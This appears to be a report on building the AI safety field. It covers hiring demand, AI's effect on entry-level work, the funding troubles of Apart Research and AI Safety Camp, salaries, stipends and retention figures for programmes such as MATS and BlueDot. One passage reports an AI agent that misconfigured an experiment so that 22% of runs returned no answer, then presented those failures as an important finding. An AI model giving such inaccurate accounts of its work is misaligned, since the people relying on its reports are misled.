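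MATS Research found growing demand for what it calls "Amplifiers", who run projects and programmes or turn research into advice for governments. Its interviewees at technical organisations still mainly wanted "Iterators", who quickly run experiments on an existing research agenda. This gives the training programmes a reasonable defence, since they have been preparing people for the jobs technical employers most want to fill. Most of the technical organisations expected "Connectors", who start new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more of the experiments.

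Since research fellowships rarely admit generalists, a few field-builders have begun to offer other routes. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, ran a three-month residency in summer 2026 to bring early-career generalists into AI safety, according to the event page for *AI Safety Needs Generalists*. The residency doesn't help the mid-career professionals in the 2026 interviews, or people who, like one reader of *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, want opportunities that "don't require relocating for months at a time".

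Policy work may need a different kind of training. The people MATS Research interviewed said many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist or how officials make policy. They recommended placing newcomers in congressional offices, government agencies or think tanks, because writing a policy paper alone teaches little about working with people who disagree. These hosts would also have to find each newcomer a supervisor, who could be an experienced official instead of one of the field's few senior researchers.

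### What AI does to entry-level work

Employers expect AI to make entry harder. The engineers and managers MATS Research interviewed said senior engineers get much more out of coding agents than juniors do. Senior engineers notice when an agent has designed a program badly and tell it what to change, while juniors often accept the result and someone later has to rewrite it. The interviewees expected demand for juniors who mainly carry out technical tasks to fall within two to five years, and people who can choose good questions and direct AI systems to become more valuable.

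A participant in a 2026 online debate about field-building guessed that perhaps half of the people who started studying or working on AI safety in the following year would never catch up with AI systems in research ability. On this view, funders should already be spending less on the earliest stages of training. The participant gave no data for the guess, which depended on a forecast that AI will outperform the best human experts around 2028.

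Others replied that newcomers can use the same AI systems to fill gaps in their knowledge, and that useful research doesn't require five years of experience. A grantmaker who funds training programmes said many people start doing useful work within a year of getting involved, so training them can still be worthwhile if little time remains. Another participant thought that most of the benefit comes from helping people understand the risks and decide what to do about them, and very little from research.

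The sceptic agreed that the argument was much weaker for policy and communications, but added that newcomers who can't contribute to research will struggle to find mentors. The difficulty finding mentors is the most worrying part of the argument, because it adds to the supervision shortage. Senior researchers who trained a junior used to get something in return, such as a few weeks of coding. If an agent can do that coding within a day, they have less reason to take on the junior.

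AI is speeding up well-defined technical work. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. METR randomly assigned them either an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, or a newer one, Fable 5. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older one achieved in eight. The pilot compared models, not levels of experience, so it doesn't show whether seniors gain more than juniors. But making a program run faster is the kind of bounded task that a supervisor might once have given to a new colleague.

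AI has also made progress on research taste, the skill that MATS Research says employers find most essential and hardest to teach. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested one part of it with eight AI research problems. A model or a human expert proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coding agent did all the programming. At least two of the 24 experts tried each problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn kept the best attempt. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 matched the best expert's score with less than half as much computing, and each attempt cost about a thirtieth as much.

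The advantage was 2.3-fold, but its size is uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.15 to 4.37. More importantly, Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the problem and a clear way to score each answer, whereas a safety researcher often has to decide which problem matters and how to tell whether it has been solved. Still, their result makes it harder to believe that taste as a whole will remain beyond AI's abilities. It also weakens the idea that newcomers are useless once AI surpasses them at research, since AI had also surpassed the best human experts on these problems.

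Tests on ordinary office research show larger gaps. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave six models 11 tasks from its own work. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) summed up whether AI could do the group's jobs as "not yet". Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models met 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for its employees. These models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgement. For instance, they suggested promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

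In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that newer models also fell short of Epoch's standard on every task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, but Fable 5.2 reached 82%. If Epoch marked both rounds the same way, the best score rose by 17 points in about a month. Forecasts of what juniors will be able to offer in two years therefore deserve little confidence, whether optimistic or pessimistic.

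AI has already taken over some entry-level tasks. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from its tests because a model usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. The newsletter Latent Space reported in September that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, saw GPT-6 Astra as the automated research intern the company had been waiting for. Yet Epoch was still growing in October despite automating some of its work, with vacancies in research, design, product and media.

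Employers still need people who notice when an agent is wrong. In one of Epoch's pilot experiments, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A newcomer who can spot such a mistake saves a supervisor time, even if the agent is the better programmer. Employers could test for this skill in an hour by giving applicants a flawed result and asking what went wrong.

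## Does scarce funding make the field elitist?

Some critics trace the field's strict selection to scarce money. In their view, a few philanthropists with limited funds pay for most AI safety research outside AI companies. Non-profits compete with those companies for staff, which drives up salaries, so each grant pays for fewer posts. An employer that can fill only two or three posts avoids risk by picking people with degrees from famous universities or experience at well-known laboratories. Most of the money goes to these expensive hires, and the low-cost programmes that admit almost anyone compete for the rest.

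All of this is plausible, but the evidence for some steps is much better than for others.

### How much money there is

A few funders dominate. Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team has 11 staff and gave away over $150 million in 2025, according to one of its members. The Long-Term Future Fund gave just under $35 million in more than 820 grants between 2017 and August 2026, according to EA Funds, which housed it. That is less than a quarter of what the Coefficient Giving team gave in 2025 alone.

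It is harder to show that money is scarce overall. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on extinction risks surveyed attendees, 59 of whom agreed to have their answers published. The published summary reports broad agreement that a shortage of talent, not funding, now holds AI safety back. This finding comes from memos that attendees wrote for the event rather than from a survey question, so there is no count of how many agreed. One critic objected that the organisers had invited mostly people who already shared a set of views. People who lead organisations have also usually secured funding for them, so they are more likely to notice a lack of good applicants than a lack of grants.

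"Talent" here often means experienced people. One respondent thought it mattered much more to attract people who could start and lead organisations than to bring in more juniors.

Funders also expect large donations from employees of AI companies, especially Anthropic. The Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, from August 2026, mentions strong interest among other funders in how to spend billions of dollars from these donors. EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what people intend to give to charity, though actual gifts may be smaller. EA Funds expects organisations that can use the money well to become scarcer than the money. It was asking for donations when it cited the estimate, and its own new fund started with about $1 million.

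### Apart Research in 2025

Two of the best-known open programmes have come close to shutting down for lack of money. One of them, Apart Research, had enough in mid-2025 to last until June and asked the public for $954,800 to run for another twelve months. The budget included $691,200 for eight full-time staff, $102,000 for travel, mostly to conferences, and $54,000 for research software and other direct programme costs. The remaining $107,600 was for the office, other overheads and the organisation that handled Apart's accounts and legal status.

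Apart said that $238,700 would fund its research and events for three months and $477,400 would fund them until the end of the year. With only $120,000, it would have had to cut staff and all its programmes. The campaign closed in July with $619,921, or 65% of the goal, according to Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research* (2026), a page of compiled public records.

Apart publicly explained how it got into this position. It had expected a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund because it had done better than planned with the previous one. By Apart's account, the fund manager who handled its application ranked it second among all those they assessed, but the fund was short of money and turned Apart down because of the size of the request. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had given less than Apart hoped and engaged little with its applications. Funders also replied late, which left Apart little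 time to look elsewhere.

In January 2025, Open Philanthropy gave $161,280 for Apart's monthly hackathons, according to Longterm Wiki. That was only about 17% of the funding Apart wanted for the year.

Apart also listed its own mistakes. It had not tracked whether the funds it depended on were running short. It had expanded on the assumption that its income would keep growing as it had from 2022 to 2024. The new budget was 40% higher than the roughly $680,000 it had raised in the previous twelve months, and Apart thought in hindsight that staying at its mid-2024 size for longer might have been better. It had also relied too much on past results when predicting grants, told too few people in the AI safety community about its work, and looked too late for donors outside the field.

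An organisation asking for donations has reason to stress its bad luck, but Apart also admits that it grew too fast, which makes its account more believable. A non-profit with a few months' reserves or fewer staff could have survived one rejected application.

Apart's trouble raising money is relevant to the dispute over elitism because its programme was for people without contacts, and it had too few contacts of its own. Grants for specific research projects were fairly easy to get, but money for bringing in people from around the world came mainly from three funders. Some newer sources were easier to reach for people who knew particular wealthy donors, and Apart thought it missed out on some because it was less well represented in the Bay Area. It thought it should have spent more time in San Francisco and London, where it could have met funders and answered their doubts in person.

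Apart Research survived but shrank. It told its supporters that its chief executive, Esben Kran, had become chairman and would stay on as interim chief executive while the board looked for a successor. By November 2025 it had about four full-time staff, half the number it had budgeted for. The hackathons kept growing, but the fellowship could not. Apart said it could not support all the qualified people who applied, and that hiring another research project manager, for about $90,000, would let it accept more of them. The weekend events stayed open to everyone, but the shortage of money limited how many people could get close supervision afterwards.

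### AI Safety Camp in 2023 and 2024

AI Safety Camp's problems began with the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose money had paid for some of the camp's grants. The camp froze $255,000 in case FTX's creditors reclaimed it, and by June 2023 it could no longer pay its three staff. The operations coordinator left, and the other two, Linda Linsefors and Remmelt Ellen, ran the ninth edition as volunteers. They still had $99,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but that money was for participants' stipends, not salaries.

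In January 2024, AI Safety Camp announced that 130 people had joined 26 projects, that the organisers had run out of savings, and that there would be no tenth edition without new money. The organisers estimated that a basic edition would cost only $58,000, nearly all of it to pay two people for four months. By then a former participant had given €5,000, and five other donors had offered $7,000 on the condition that the camp raise another $21,000.

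Unlike Apart, the camp had lost a grant because a funder doubted the quality of the work. Oliver Habryka, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, said he had assessed the project leads of an earlier online edition and was unexcited by almost all of them. They seemed markedly weaker to him than those of previous years. He considered funding only the teams he liked, but there were too few.

In the discussion below the announcement, a critic thought there was at least a 30% chance that funders had a good reason for refusing. The camp listed only two papers from 2022 or later, and the critic expected the best applicants to choose MATS instead. The critic also questioned Ellen's ability to recognise good research, because Ellen had promoted arguments by another writer that several researchers considered worthless.

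Linsefors replied that the camp was not meant to be another MATS. It gave newcomers a chance to work on a real project, used leaders whom MATS would never have recruited, and admitted people whom more selective programmes had missed. She argued that anyone who thinks only programmes like MATS are worth running must believe that only the top talent matters and that MATS never rejects anyone worth accepting.

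She is right that selection is far from perfect, judging by MATS's own data. But a funder could refuse the camp without believing either of those things, simply because it thought the same money would do more good elsewhere. The critic's case is also incomplete, because a count of the camp's papers leaves out whatever its participants published later. Linsefors thought most of the camp's value came from what people learned.

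Private donors rescued the camp. By mid-2024, Ellen reported that it had raised enough to pay the organisers for their past work and for the tenth edition, with some left over for stipends. *Funding Case* (Remmelt, Linsefors and Kralisch, 2024) lists the income for the previous twelve months as $65,500 from the crowdfunding site Manifund, $7,500 from other private donors and $30,000 from individual evaluators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund gave the camp nothing in its main round. It told the camp that about 100 projects had applied, and that money had become tighter since Open Philanthropy stopped funding the rationalist community, a movement that overlaps with effective altruism. Because there are so few funders, when one leaves an area, competition for money from the others quickly increases.

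AI Safety Camp's tenth edition drew 405 applications, 65% more than the year before, but had only 19% more projects. Even a programme that wants to take as many people as possible becomes more selective when applications grow this much faster than places. For the eleventh edition, which went ahead in January 2026, the organisers asked for another $40,000, which together with their reserves would pay two of them $30,500 each. In early 2026, the camp was raising $126,000 to cover the basic costs of a twelfth edition, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had agreed to match donations.

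### Which programmes run short

Apart's campaign ended $334,879 below its goal. That shortfall is about 0.2% of what Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away that year, and a basic edition of AI Safety Camp would have cost less than 0.1% of that total. Coefficient Giving could have paid for both, so a general lack of money doesn't explain why the two programmes nearly closed.

Funders also don't seem to avoid programmes for being open. BlueDot Impact is among the team's largest grantees, and Kairos, whose SPAR programme accepts people with no research experience, received $50 million for two years. This is the best evidence against the idea that open programmes get only leftover funding. SPAR uses more senior mentors than AI Safety Camp, so a funder who cares about research quality may see it as a safer choice, but it is still much closer to a low-barrier route than to an elite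 fellowship.

The organisers of AI Safety Camp gave several reasons why Open Philanthropy had not funded them. They said its grant programmes were for university courses, individuals early in their careers, or projects that selected "highly talented" young people. The camp fit none of these categories, so it had submitted only one brief application, in 2023. Ellen had also publicly criticised Open Philanthropy for supporting AI companies, and the organisers would not change their research topics to please a funder. The preference for programmes that select for talent fits the charge of elitism fairly well. The other reasons reflect an ordinary disagreement about AI policy and research, made more serious by the lack of other large funders.

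An organisation can also be too big for the small funders and not interesting enough to the big one. The Long-Term Future Fund is closing, and its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, expects most grants to be under $150,000 and very few to be over $300,000. The cost of an AI Safety Camp edition is within this range, but Apart's request was three times the higher figure. The new fund also prefers new projects because it thinks institutional funders already serve established organisations well. Those funders did not serve Apart well in 2025, and AI Safety Camp, which has run since 2018, may struggle to present another edition as new.

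Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that Longview Philanthropy is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund. Small donors will therefore have fewer funds to give through. A new platform, Lightcone Commons, expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round. Evaluators rank the applications, and each donor decides which evaluators to follow. This involves more people in funding decisions, but the donors include Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who already supply much of the field's money.

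The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, shows how much depends on a few rich people. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that gifts from about 350 donors left it well short of its $6 million target. In January 2026 one donor offered $2.9 million to meet the target, and soon afterwards Moskovitz gave $10 million. These two gifts came to about four times as much as everyone else had given. MIRI had expected to spend much of the year raising money and no longer needed to. A little-known programme in Harare or Bogotá could do equally good work without such a donor ever hearing of it.

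### What $1 million buys

AI companies plausibly push up salaries at non-profits. *There should be more AI safety orgs*, written in 2023 by the founder of Apollo Research, says in passing that the leading companies offer so much more money, status, computing power and mentoring that they could probably hire away anyone they wanted from a new organisation. But this is one founder's opinion, and it doesn't show how much non-profits raise pay in response.

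Pay has not risen everywhere. The Astra Fellowship pays $8,400 a month, which would come to $100,800 over a full year. Apart budgeted less than that for its staff, an average of $86,400 each, and the two AI Safety Camp organisers were prepared to run an edition for $30,500 each. If competition from AI companies is raising salaries, it is raising them mainly for researchers those companies might hire, and much less for people who run open programmes.

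*There should be more AI safety orgs* suggested that funders offer new research groups $100,000 to $300,000 per person for a year, including salary, computing, food, office space and equipment. The table shows what $1 million would buy if a senior researcher costs $300,000 a year, the top of that range, rounded down to whole posts or editions.

| What the money buys | Cost of each | Number for $1 million |
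|---|---|---|
| A year of one employee at Apart's average pay | $86,400 | 11 |
| A year of one employee at Apart, including all other costs | $119,350 | 8 |
| A year of one senior researcher, including all other costs | $300,000 | 3 |
| An edition of AI Safety Camp, basic costs | $126,000 | 7 |

The fair comparison is eight posts against three, not 11 against three, because the $86,400 used to get 11 covers only pay. Apart's full budget divided by its eight staff is $119,350 each. The difference is still large, and it would be larger if senior pay has risen since 2023. A non-profit that had to spend $500,000 a year to keep someone from joining an AI company could afford only two such people with the same money.

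The number of posts also doesn't show who would supervise the people in them. Suppose a new non-profit pays $119,350 for each junior and $300,000 for each senior researcher, who can guide three juniors. One senior and five juniors would cost $896,750, but two of the juniors would have no supervisor. Two seniors and three juniors would cost $958,050. The second team has one person fewer, but every junior has a supervisor and the seniors could guide three more when the next grant arrives. A funder who wants more openings for beginners may therefore do better to pay for a senior researcher, provided that person spends time on training.

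The example covers only one year, and an employee will want to know who pays for the second. It also leaves out the cost of choosing among hundreds of applicants, and any difference in the value of what people produce. Seven more editions of AI Safety Camp would need organisers and nearly 200 project leaders, and a grant can't produce them immediately.

### The dispute over high pay

Supporters of high salaries argue that most able people will not take a large pay cut for a cause, especially if they have children or live in San Francisco. One participant in an online debate said that safety organisations can't expect all talented people to work for them "just out of the goodness of their hearts". Good pay also lets people without savings take part. The founder of Apollo Research similarly argues that almost nobody with a family or an established career is willing to risk doing independent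 research on short grants.

In theory, even extremely high pay can be worth the cost. Suppose a foundation that gives away $500 million a year raises its chief executive's salary from $400,000 to $4 million. If the higher salary attracts someone who uses the money just 1% better, the foundation does an extra $5 million worth of good for an extra $3.6 million in pay. But nobody can tell in advance which candidate will be 1% better, and the critic of high salaries who offered this example distrusted it because similar calculations can justify almost any salary for almost anyone.

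This critic was worried about effective altruist organisations that regularly paid salaries above $150,000, but had no objection to $80,000. Higher pay attracts more people who aren't applying mainly to do good, and the critic thought their motives would affect the work. A less committed researcher might choose the most interesting question instead of the most useful one, and a less committed manager might hire similar people. The critic had seen two such people in a group of about twelve cause so much conflict that some of the best staff nearly left. Others worried that a non-profit with a large payroll would need investors or paying customers, and would start choosing its work to suit them.

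A researcher who had studied the psychology of effective altruism replied that low pay is a poor way to find committed people. In a study of the general public, willingness to give to distant strangers correlated only weakly (about 0.24) with willingness to choose the most effective way of helping, so one trait accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. Many people who would accept a low salary don't care much about effectiveness, and some who do care would refuse it. The researcher suggested that employers test directly for the traits they want, for example by looking at how applicants handle evidence against their own views.

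This evidence is limited. Another researcher pointed out that 0.24 is a fairly large correlation for personality psychology, and that the questionnaires were designed to predict interest in effective altruism, not to measure how the two traits relate. Accepting a low salary is also not quite the same as giving to strangers. A third participant thought that as applicants learn to say what employers want to hear, financial sacrifice becomes more useful as evidence.

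But low pay is much harder for some applicants to accept than for others. Someone with family money can comfortably accept $60,000 in London, while someone who supports their parents may not be able to, however committed they are. An employer who treats low pay as a test of commitment will therefore select partly for wealth, which is elitism in the worse sense. Similarly, only people with savings could have run AI Safety Camp's ninth edition without pay, and the organisers said theirs had run out.

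One compromise is to pay close to the market rate in ordinary jobs and a smaller share of it in the best-paid ones. The critic of high salaries suggested that a person who could earn $200,000 elsewhere might receive $120,000. A million dollars in pay would then cover eight such people instead of five. People without savings can still afford to take the jobs, and there is money left for more posts. The compromise would work badly for the few senior researchers whom AI companies most want, but a non-profit can pay them more without raising everyone's salary.

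### Stipends for people without savings

Part-time programmes face a similar choice. AI Safety Camp asked for up to $300,000 for its eleventh edition, including about $230,000 for stipends. Project leaders would get $1,500 and other team members $1,000, if they said the money would help. Remmelt and colleagues argued that stipends make people more committed to finishing and let young researchers do without a second job.

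Linsefors nevertheless called stipends the least cost-effective part of the camp. She calculated that they made up 76% of the full budget and agreed with a critic that they provided little more than 20% of the value. If those shares are right, a dollar spent on running the camp did about 13 times as much good, on average, as a dollar spent on stipends. The 20% is a guess, but even at 40% the ratio would be nearly five to one.

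These are averages, though, and the camp has to pay its organisers only once per edition. It must then decide whether $1,000 does more good as a stipend or as savings toward the next edition. Linsefors would save it, except that she thought stipends for people in low-income countries were probably worth paying. For the tenth edition, these would have cost at most $28,000, compared with up to $78,000 for the remaining team members and $36,000 for project leaders.

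Her view makes sense for payments of this size. A team member works about 140 hours, so $1,000 comes to roughly $7 an hour. Few people outside low-income countries could give up paid work for that, so a small stipend for everyone would mostly go to people who would have taken part anyway.

The argument doesn't carry over to full-time fellowships. Few people with rent to pay could spend twelve weeks at MATS without its stipend, so cutting the stipend would save money by excluding them. Any estimate of a stipend's value also has to include people who never apply because they can't afford to, and they will be missing from participant surveys and organisers' impressions. A programme with money to spare could test the effect of stipends by announcing them for some projects and not others, then comparing who applies.

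### Whether more money would change who gets in

A lack of money doesn't seem to explain employers' caution, since there is little sign that better-funded employers take more chances on unusual candidates. Some would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire, and doubling every budget would not make it easier to judge a stranger.

More money could still help indirectly by paying for new organisations. The founder of Apollo Research guessed in 2023 that for every place in the field there were two people who could be useful within a month, or as many as 20 if you include those who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring. This was an intuition from one hiring round and from seeing good people rejected elsewhere, and the field has grown a lot since then.

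*There should be more AI safety orgs* also answers the argument that selection should be strict because a few people produce most of the results. If that was true of the few hundred people then in the field, it would also be true of 10,000 or a million, so the argument can't show when the field should stop growing. Exceptional people also get more done with a team. On the shortage of mentors, the founder replied that many good ones worked at AI companies and trained few newcomers, while some fairly junior people would mentor well if they had an organisation to do it in. A new group could spend its first year repeating or extending other people's research.

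The reply about mentors is the weakest part. Junior mentors can help, as AI Safety Camp has found, but Habryka refused to fund the camp because he thought its project leaders were too weak. Funding can quickly pay for a new organisation's salaries, but its staff need much longer to develop good research judgement.

Starting a new organisation is also easiest for people who can live for months without a salary. EA Funds argues that whether a trial project happens often depends on a first grant of $25,000. In the 2026 debate on field-building, one participant proposed insurance for people who leave a job to start a project. If the project failed and they couldn't find other decent work, a funder would pay them $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years. One person could receive up to $300,000, but the proposer expected most to find a job within months. The insurance would matter most to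 people without savings or family to support them. But the funder would again have to judge people it barely knows to decide whom to insure.

Funders find that as difficult as employers do. Linsefors has described moving from Sweden to a shared house in London, where she met someone whose advice helped her get a grant. She finds it very hard to explain a project to a stranger in 500 words, because she has to guess what the reader already knows and which doubts they will have. People who know the grantmakers don't have to guess. The Long-Term Future Fund took applications from anyone, without an introduction, and the Transformative AI Fund plans to do the same. Funders could also publish the doubts that most often lead them to refuse, and answer an applicant's questions before the final decision. That would take some staff time, but the expense would be very small compared with the grants.

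## How many participants stay in the field

Funders pay for entry programmes mainly because they hope participants will go on to work in AI safety. Retention is the share of a programme's participants who work in the field at a stated later date. To measure it, evaluators must decide what counts as working in the field, choose the date, and find out what every participant was doing then, including those who no longer answer emails.

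Few programmes have done all of this. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), the evaluation specialist Laura Thomas-Walters checked what 17 programmes had published. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results, and none had chosen its measures of success before a cohort started. Several gave different figures in different places. ML4Good responded to the audit by publishing its own assessment, with a response rate and an attempt to estimate results for people who had not replied.

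The most detailed follow-ups date from before 2025 and describe smaller programmes, some of which have since changed a good deal.

### Camps, courses and hackathons

AI Safety Camp is the only one of the 17 programmes to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Around the start of 2024, the consultancy Arb Research looked up the publications of 101 participants from the camp's fourth to sixth editions, which ran online. Twenty-one had published on AI or AI safety since the camp but not before it, not counting the camp project and any work that followed from it. Arb then excluded people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight (7.9% of the sample) who had plausibly changed direction after the camp. Arb estimated, with 70% confidence, that 5–10% of participants become researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field.

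These researchers are a much smaller group than the people who stay in the field. The count leaves out participants who were already researchers and still are, as well as engineers and policy advisers who never publish, but it includes someone who published one paper and then left to work at a bank.

Arb also surveyed past participants, and 24 of 249 answered. Seventeen of the 24 (71%) worked in AI safety or had a side project in it. Four (17%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. If nobody else would have said the same, that is only 1.6% of all 249. Arb relied more on the publication records because people with very good or very bad experiences are more likely to answer a survey.

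Arb estimated the cost of each new researcher by assuming that an edition has 100 participants and costs between $60,000 and $300,000. If 10% of participants become researchers, each one costs $6,000 to $30,000. If 5% do, each one costs $12,000 to $60,000. The full range is therefore $6,000 to $60,000, but Arb's headline figure is $12,000 to $30,000 because it pairs the cheapest edition with the 5% rate and the most expensive with the 10% rate.

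Arb declared a conflict of interest. Two of its directors had attended the camp, and the camp's organisers commented on a draft. An Arb co-founder was also among the survey respondents who called the camp pivotal. The investigator worked independently and had expected to find hardly any real changes of direction. Counting publications leaves little room for favouritism, but deciding which 13 of the 21 new authors to exclude took more judgement.

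In a comment on the audit, Ryan Kidd of MATS suggested that the camp had commissioned it because the camp was struggling to raise money, and that better-funded programmes had less reason to do the same. Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail several times but never published the results. Better evidence on retention may therefore exist, but applicants and smaller donors can't see it.

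BlueDot Impact accepted 342 people onto its 2022 alignment course, of whom 18 (5%) already worked on AI safety. In January 2024, about two years later, it tried to trace all of them through a survey, LinkedIn, personal websites and blogs. It counted 123 working roughly full-time on AI safety, which is 36% of those accepted (BlueDot gives 37%). BlueDot's *2022 AI alignment course impact* puts the cost of the course at about £440 per student.

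This is the most informative follow-up of an open programme, because the search could still find people who ignored the survey, and the total included everyone. But BlueDot staff judged their own former students, some profiles were probably out of date, and people in government jobs may leave little trace online. The 342 people were offered places but did not necessarily finish the course, and BlueDot had no reliable record of who attended the sessions in 2022.

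BlueDot estimates that the course drew in 20 people who had shown no interest in a career in AI safety when they applied, and it thinks most of them would otherwise be doing something else. Another 85 already hoped to work in AI safety, and BlueDot believes the course got them there sooner. These 105 people account for the rise in the total from 18 to 123 only if all 18 of the original group were still in the field, which BlueDot does not say.

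BlueDot's more recent figures are harder to interpret. BlueDot Impact now says on its website that 25% of graduates land "impactful roles" within six months of completing a course. Thomas-Walters found no definition of such a role, no total number of people and no method. If the 25% applied to all of BlueDot's more than 10,000 alumni, that would be at least 2,500 people, more than twice the 2025 estimate for the entire field. Some of these roles may be outside AI safety, or BlueDot may have counted only recent courses. According to 80,000 Hours, nearly 1,000 alumni hold full-time AI safety jobs, which would be about 10% of 10,000. This is well below the 36% for 2022, though many newer students have had less time to find a job.

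Kairos, which runs SPAR, has counted how many past participants work full-time in AI safety, but hasn't given the total number of participants. For the 2026 count, an AI agent searched for people from all its programmes, and staff checked each one by hand. They found about 80 people at what Kairos considers core safety organisations. Kairos said in autumn 2025 that it had trained over 600 people in its first year, and it has trained many more since, so those 80 are at most about 13% of participants. But Kairos describes the count as conservative, with a high bar for which employers qualify, and some participants were still students. The count also doesn't separate SPAR from Kairos's programme for organisers of university groups, so readers can't calculate a retention rate for SPAR alone.

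The 30 job placements that Apart Research reported in November 2025 have the same problem. They equal 29% of its 105 fellows or 0.6% of its more than 5,000 hackathon participants, but neither figure is a correct placement rate because the list mixes people who came through different stages. One person joined METR largely because of a hackathon project, while others credit the fellowship. Apart admits that it had tracked few participants at local sites, where organisers told it of several more career changes, so the real number is probably higher. The placement count also doesn't show whether people still have those jobs.

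Adding up the programmes' totals would overstate how many people entered the field, because some people would be counted more than once. One former AI Safety Camp participant left a job, took BlueDot's course while working on the camp project, then went to MATS and became an independent researcher. All three organisations could count this person as a success, which is reasonable if each wants to know where its own participants are.

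### Bootcamps and fellowships

ARENA surveys everyone who finishes its bootcamp, but very early, on the last day. The bootcamp is as selective as the best-known fellowships. In spring 2026, 571 people applied and 27 started. All 26 who finished filled in the survey. ARENA reports that six had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety starting within four months, and that all six had their offers before the bootcamp began. Six more were in hiring processes, eight were applying and five planned to apply. The last participant intended to work where AI safety overlaps with biosecurity.

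Earlier cohorts look similar. At the end of the autumn 2025 bootcamp, ARENA found that four of 27 participants had confirmed offers, including offers to continue work they were already doing. In February 2026, ARENA reported that four of 29 participants were in recruitment processes and another 24 were applying or planning to apply. These are mostly intentions, stated at the end of an enjoyable month among AI safety researchers. ARENA already introduces its participants to alumni who now work in the field, so it could survey whole cohorts again a year later.

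MATS has published more about its alumni than any other fellowship has. In early to mid 2024, it surveyed people from its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 (46%) responded. Of those, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control and another 29% were doing independent alignment research, for a total of 78% in alignment work.

The 29% doing independent research might not stay in the field, because such work often depends on a grant of a few months. One respondent had spent years applying for AI safety jobs and found short grants "too stressful for me now that I've tried it". The 49% in jobs or internships also included people in temporary positions. When MATS asked what would help them, 39% of the alumni chose job recommendations, which suggests that many people in the field that spring were still looking for a secure position.

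MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. The unsigned analysis of MATS's selection data covers 106 of them, from cohorts that began in summer 2023 or later. Its table of results by cohort implies that 101 of the 106 (95%) worked at an AI safety organisation, but the text beneath gives "50–80%+". The table also implies that 86 of the 106 worked at a leading AI company. Someone could be in both categories if a safety team at such a company counts as a safety organisation, but the shares are so high that whoever prepared the table probably misread some responses.

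MATS warns on this page that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond, and it treats the results as an upper limit. It gives no response rate. Nearly a third of the 106 respondents belonged to the summer 2025 cohort or its extension, so they had apparently only just finished or were still at MATS, and their answers are little evidence of who stays in the field.

MATS claimed in an advertisement for its summer 2026 programme that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. It had trained 446 fellows by then, so the claim implies about 350 people, but MATS did not explain how it had counted them. Comparing the 80% with the 78% from 2024 doesn't show whether retention has been steady, because MATS has many newer alumni and the wording now includes security. Kidd says that MATS is preparing an updated analysis.

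The largest dataset comes from outside the programmes. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, by Christopher Clay, uses the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and Apart. Of these people, 72 (11.1%) had done another fellowship afterwards. The share was 6.9% for MATS and 20.2% for ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge. Thirteen people had done one fellowship before and another after.

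Clay thought it inefficient for more than a tenth of fellows to repeat a stage meant to lead to a job. A reader was less worried, noting that some people need six months of paid training to change careers, while others need three. Both views are plausible, and the profiles can't show whether people chose a second fellowship or took one because nobody had hired them. A retention survey would probably count someone on a second fellowship as working in the field.

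Clay also estimated that about 80% of the fellows still worked in AI safety. Several readers were surprised that the figure was so high, and Clay replied that it was based on quick judgements made with help from AI tools, without a formal definition of working in AI safety. The dataset includes people who were still doing a fellowship and leaves out anyone who doesn't mention the fellowship on LinkedIn. People who have moved to another career have less reason to list it, so the true figure is probably lower.

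Two smaller fellowships have given similar figures. The policy-focused Talos Fellowship told donors that 70% of its alumni (58 of 83) had outcomes it counted as good, and LASR Labs told applicants that 90% of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security. Thomas-Walters found no published report supporting either figure. The LASR Labs figure could include people who have since left the field.

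### The results side by side

The first four rows of the table contain historical figures. The percentages can't be used to rank the programmes because they are based on different definitions and the selective programmes mostly admit people who already want this career.

| Programme | Who checked, and when | People covered | Counted as in the field | Time since taking part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
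| AI Safety Camp, editions 4–6 | Arb Research, about 2024 | 101, from publication records | First AI publication, with no earlier research in a related field | Varied | 8 people (8%) |
| AI Safety Camp, all editions surveyed | Arb Research, about 2024 | 24 of 249 (10%) | AI safety work or a side project | Varied | 71% of answers |
| BlueDot's 2022 course | BlueDot Impact, 2024 | 342, from a search and a survey | Roughly full-time AI safety work | About two years | 123 people (36%) |
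| MATS, first four programmes | MATS, 2024 | 72 of about 157 (46%) | Job, internship or independent research in alignment | About six months to over two years | 78% of answers |
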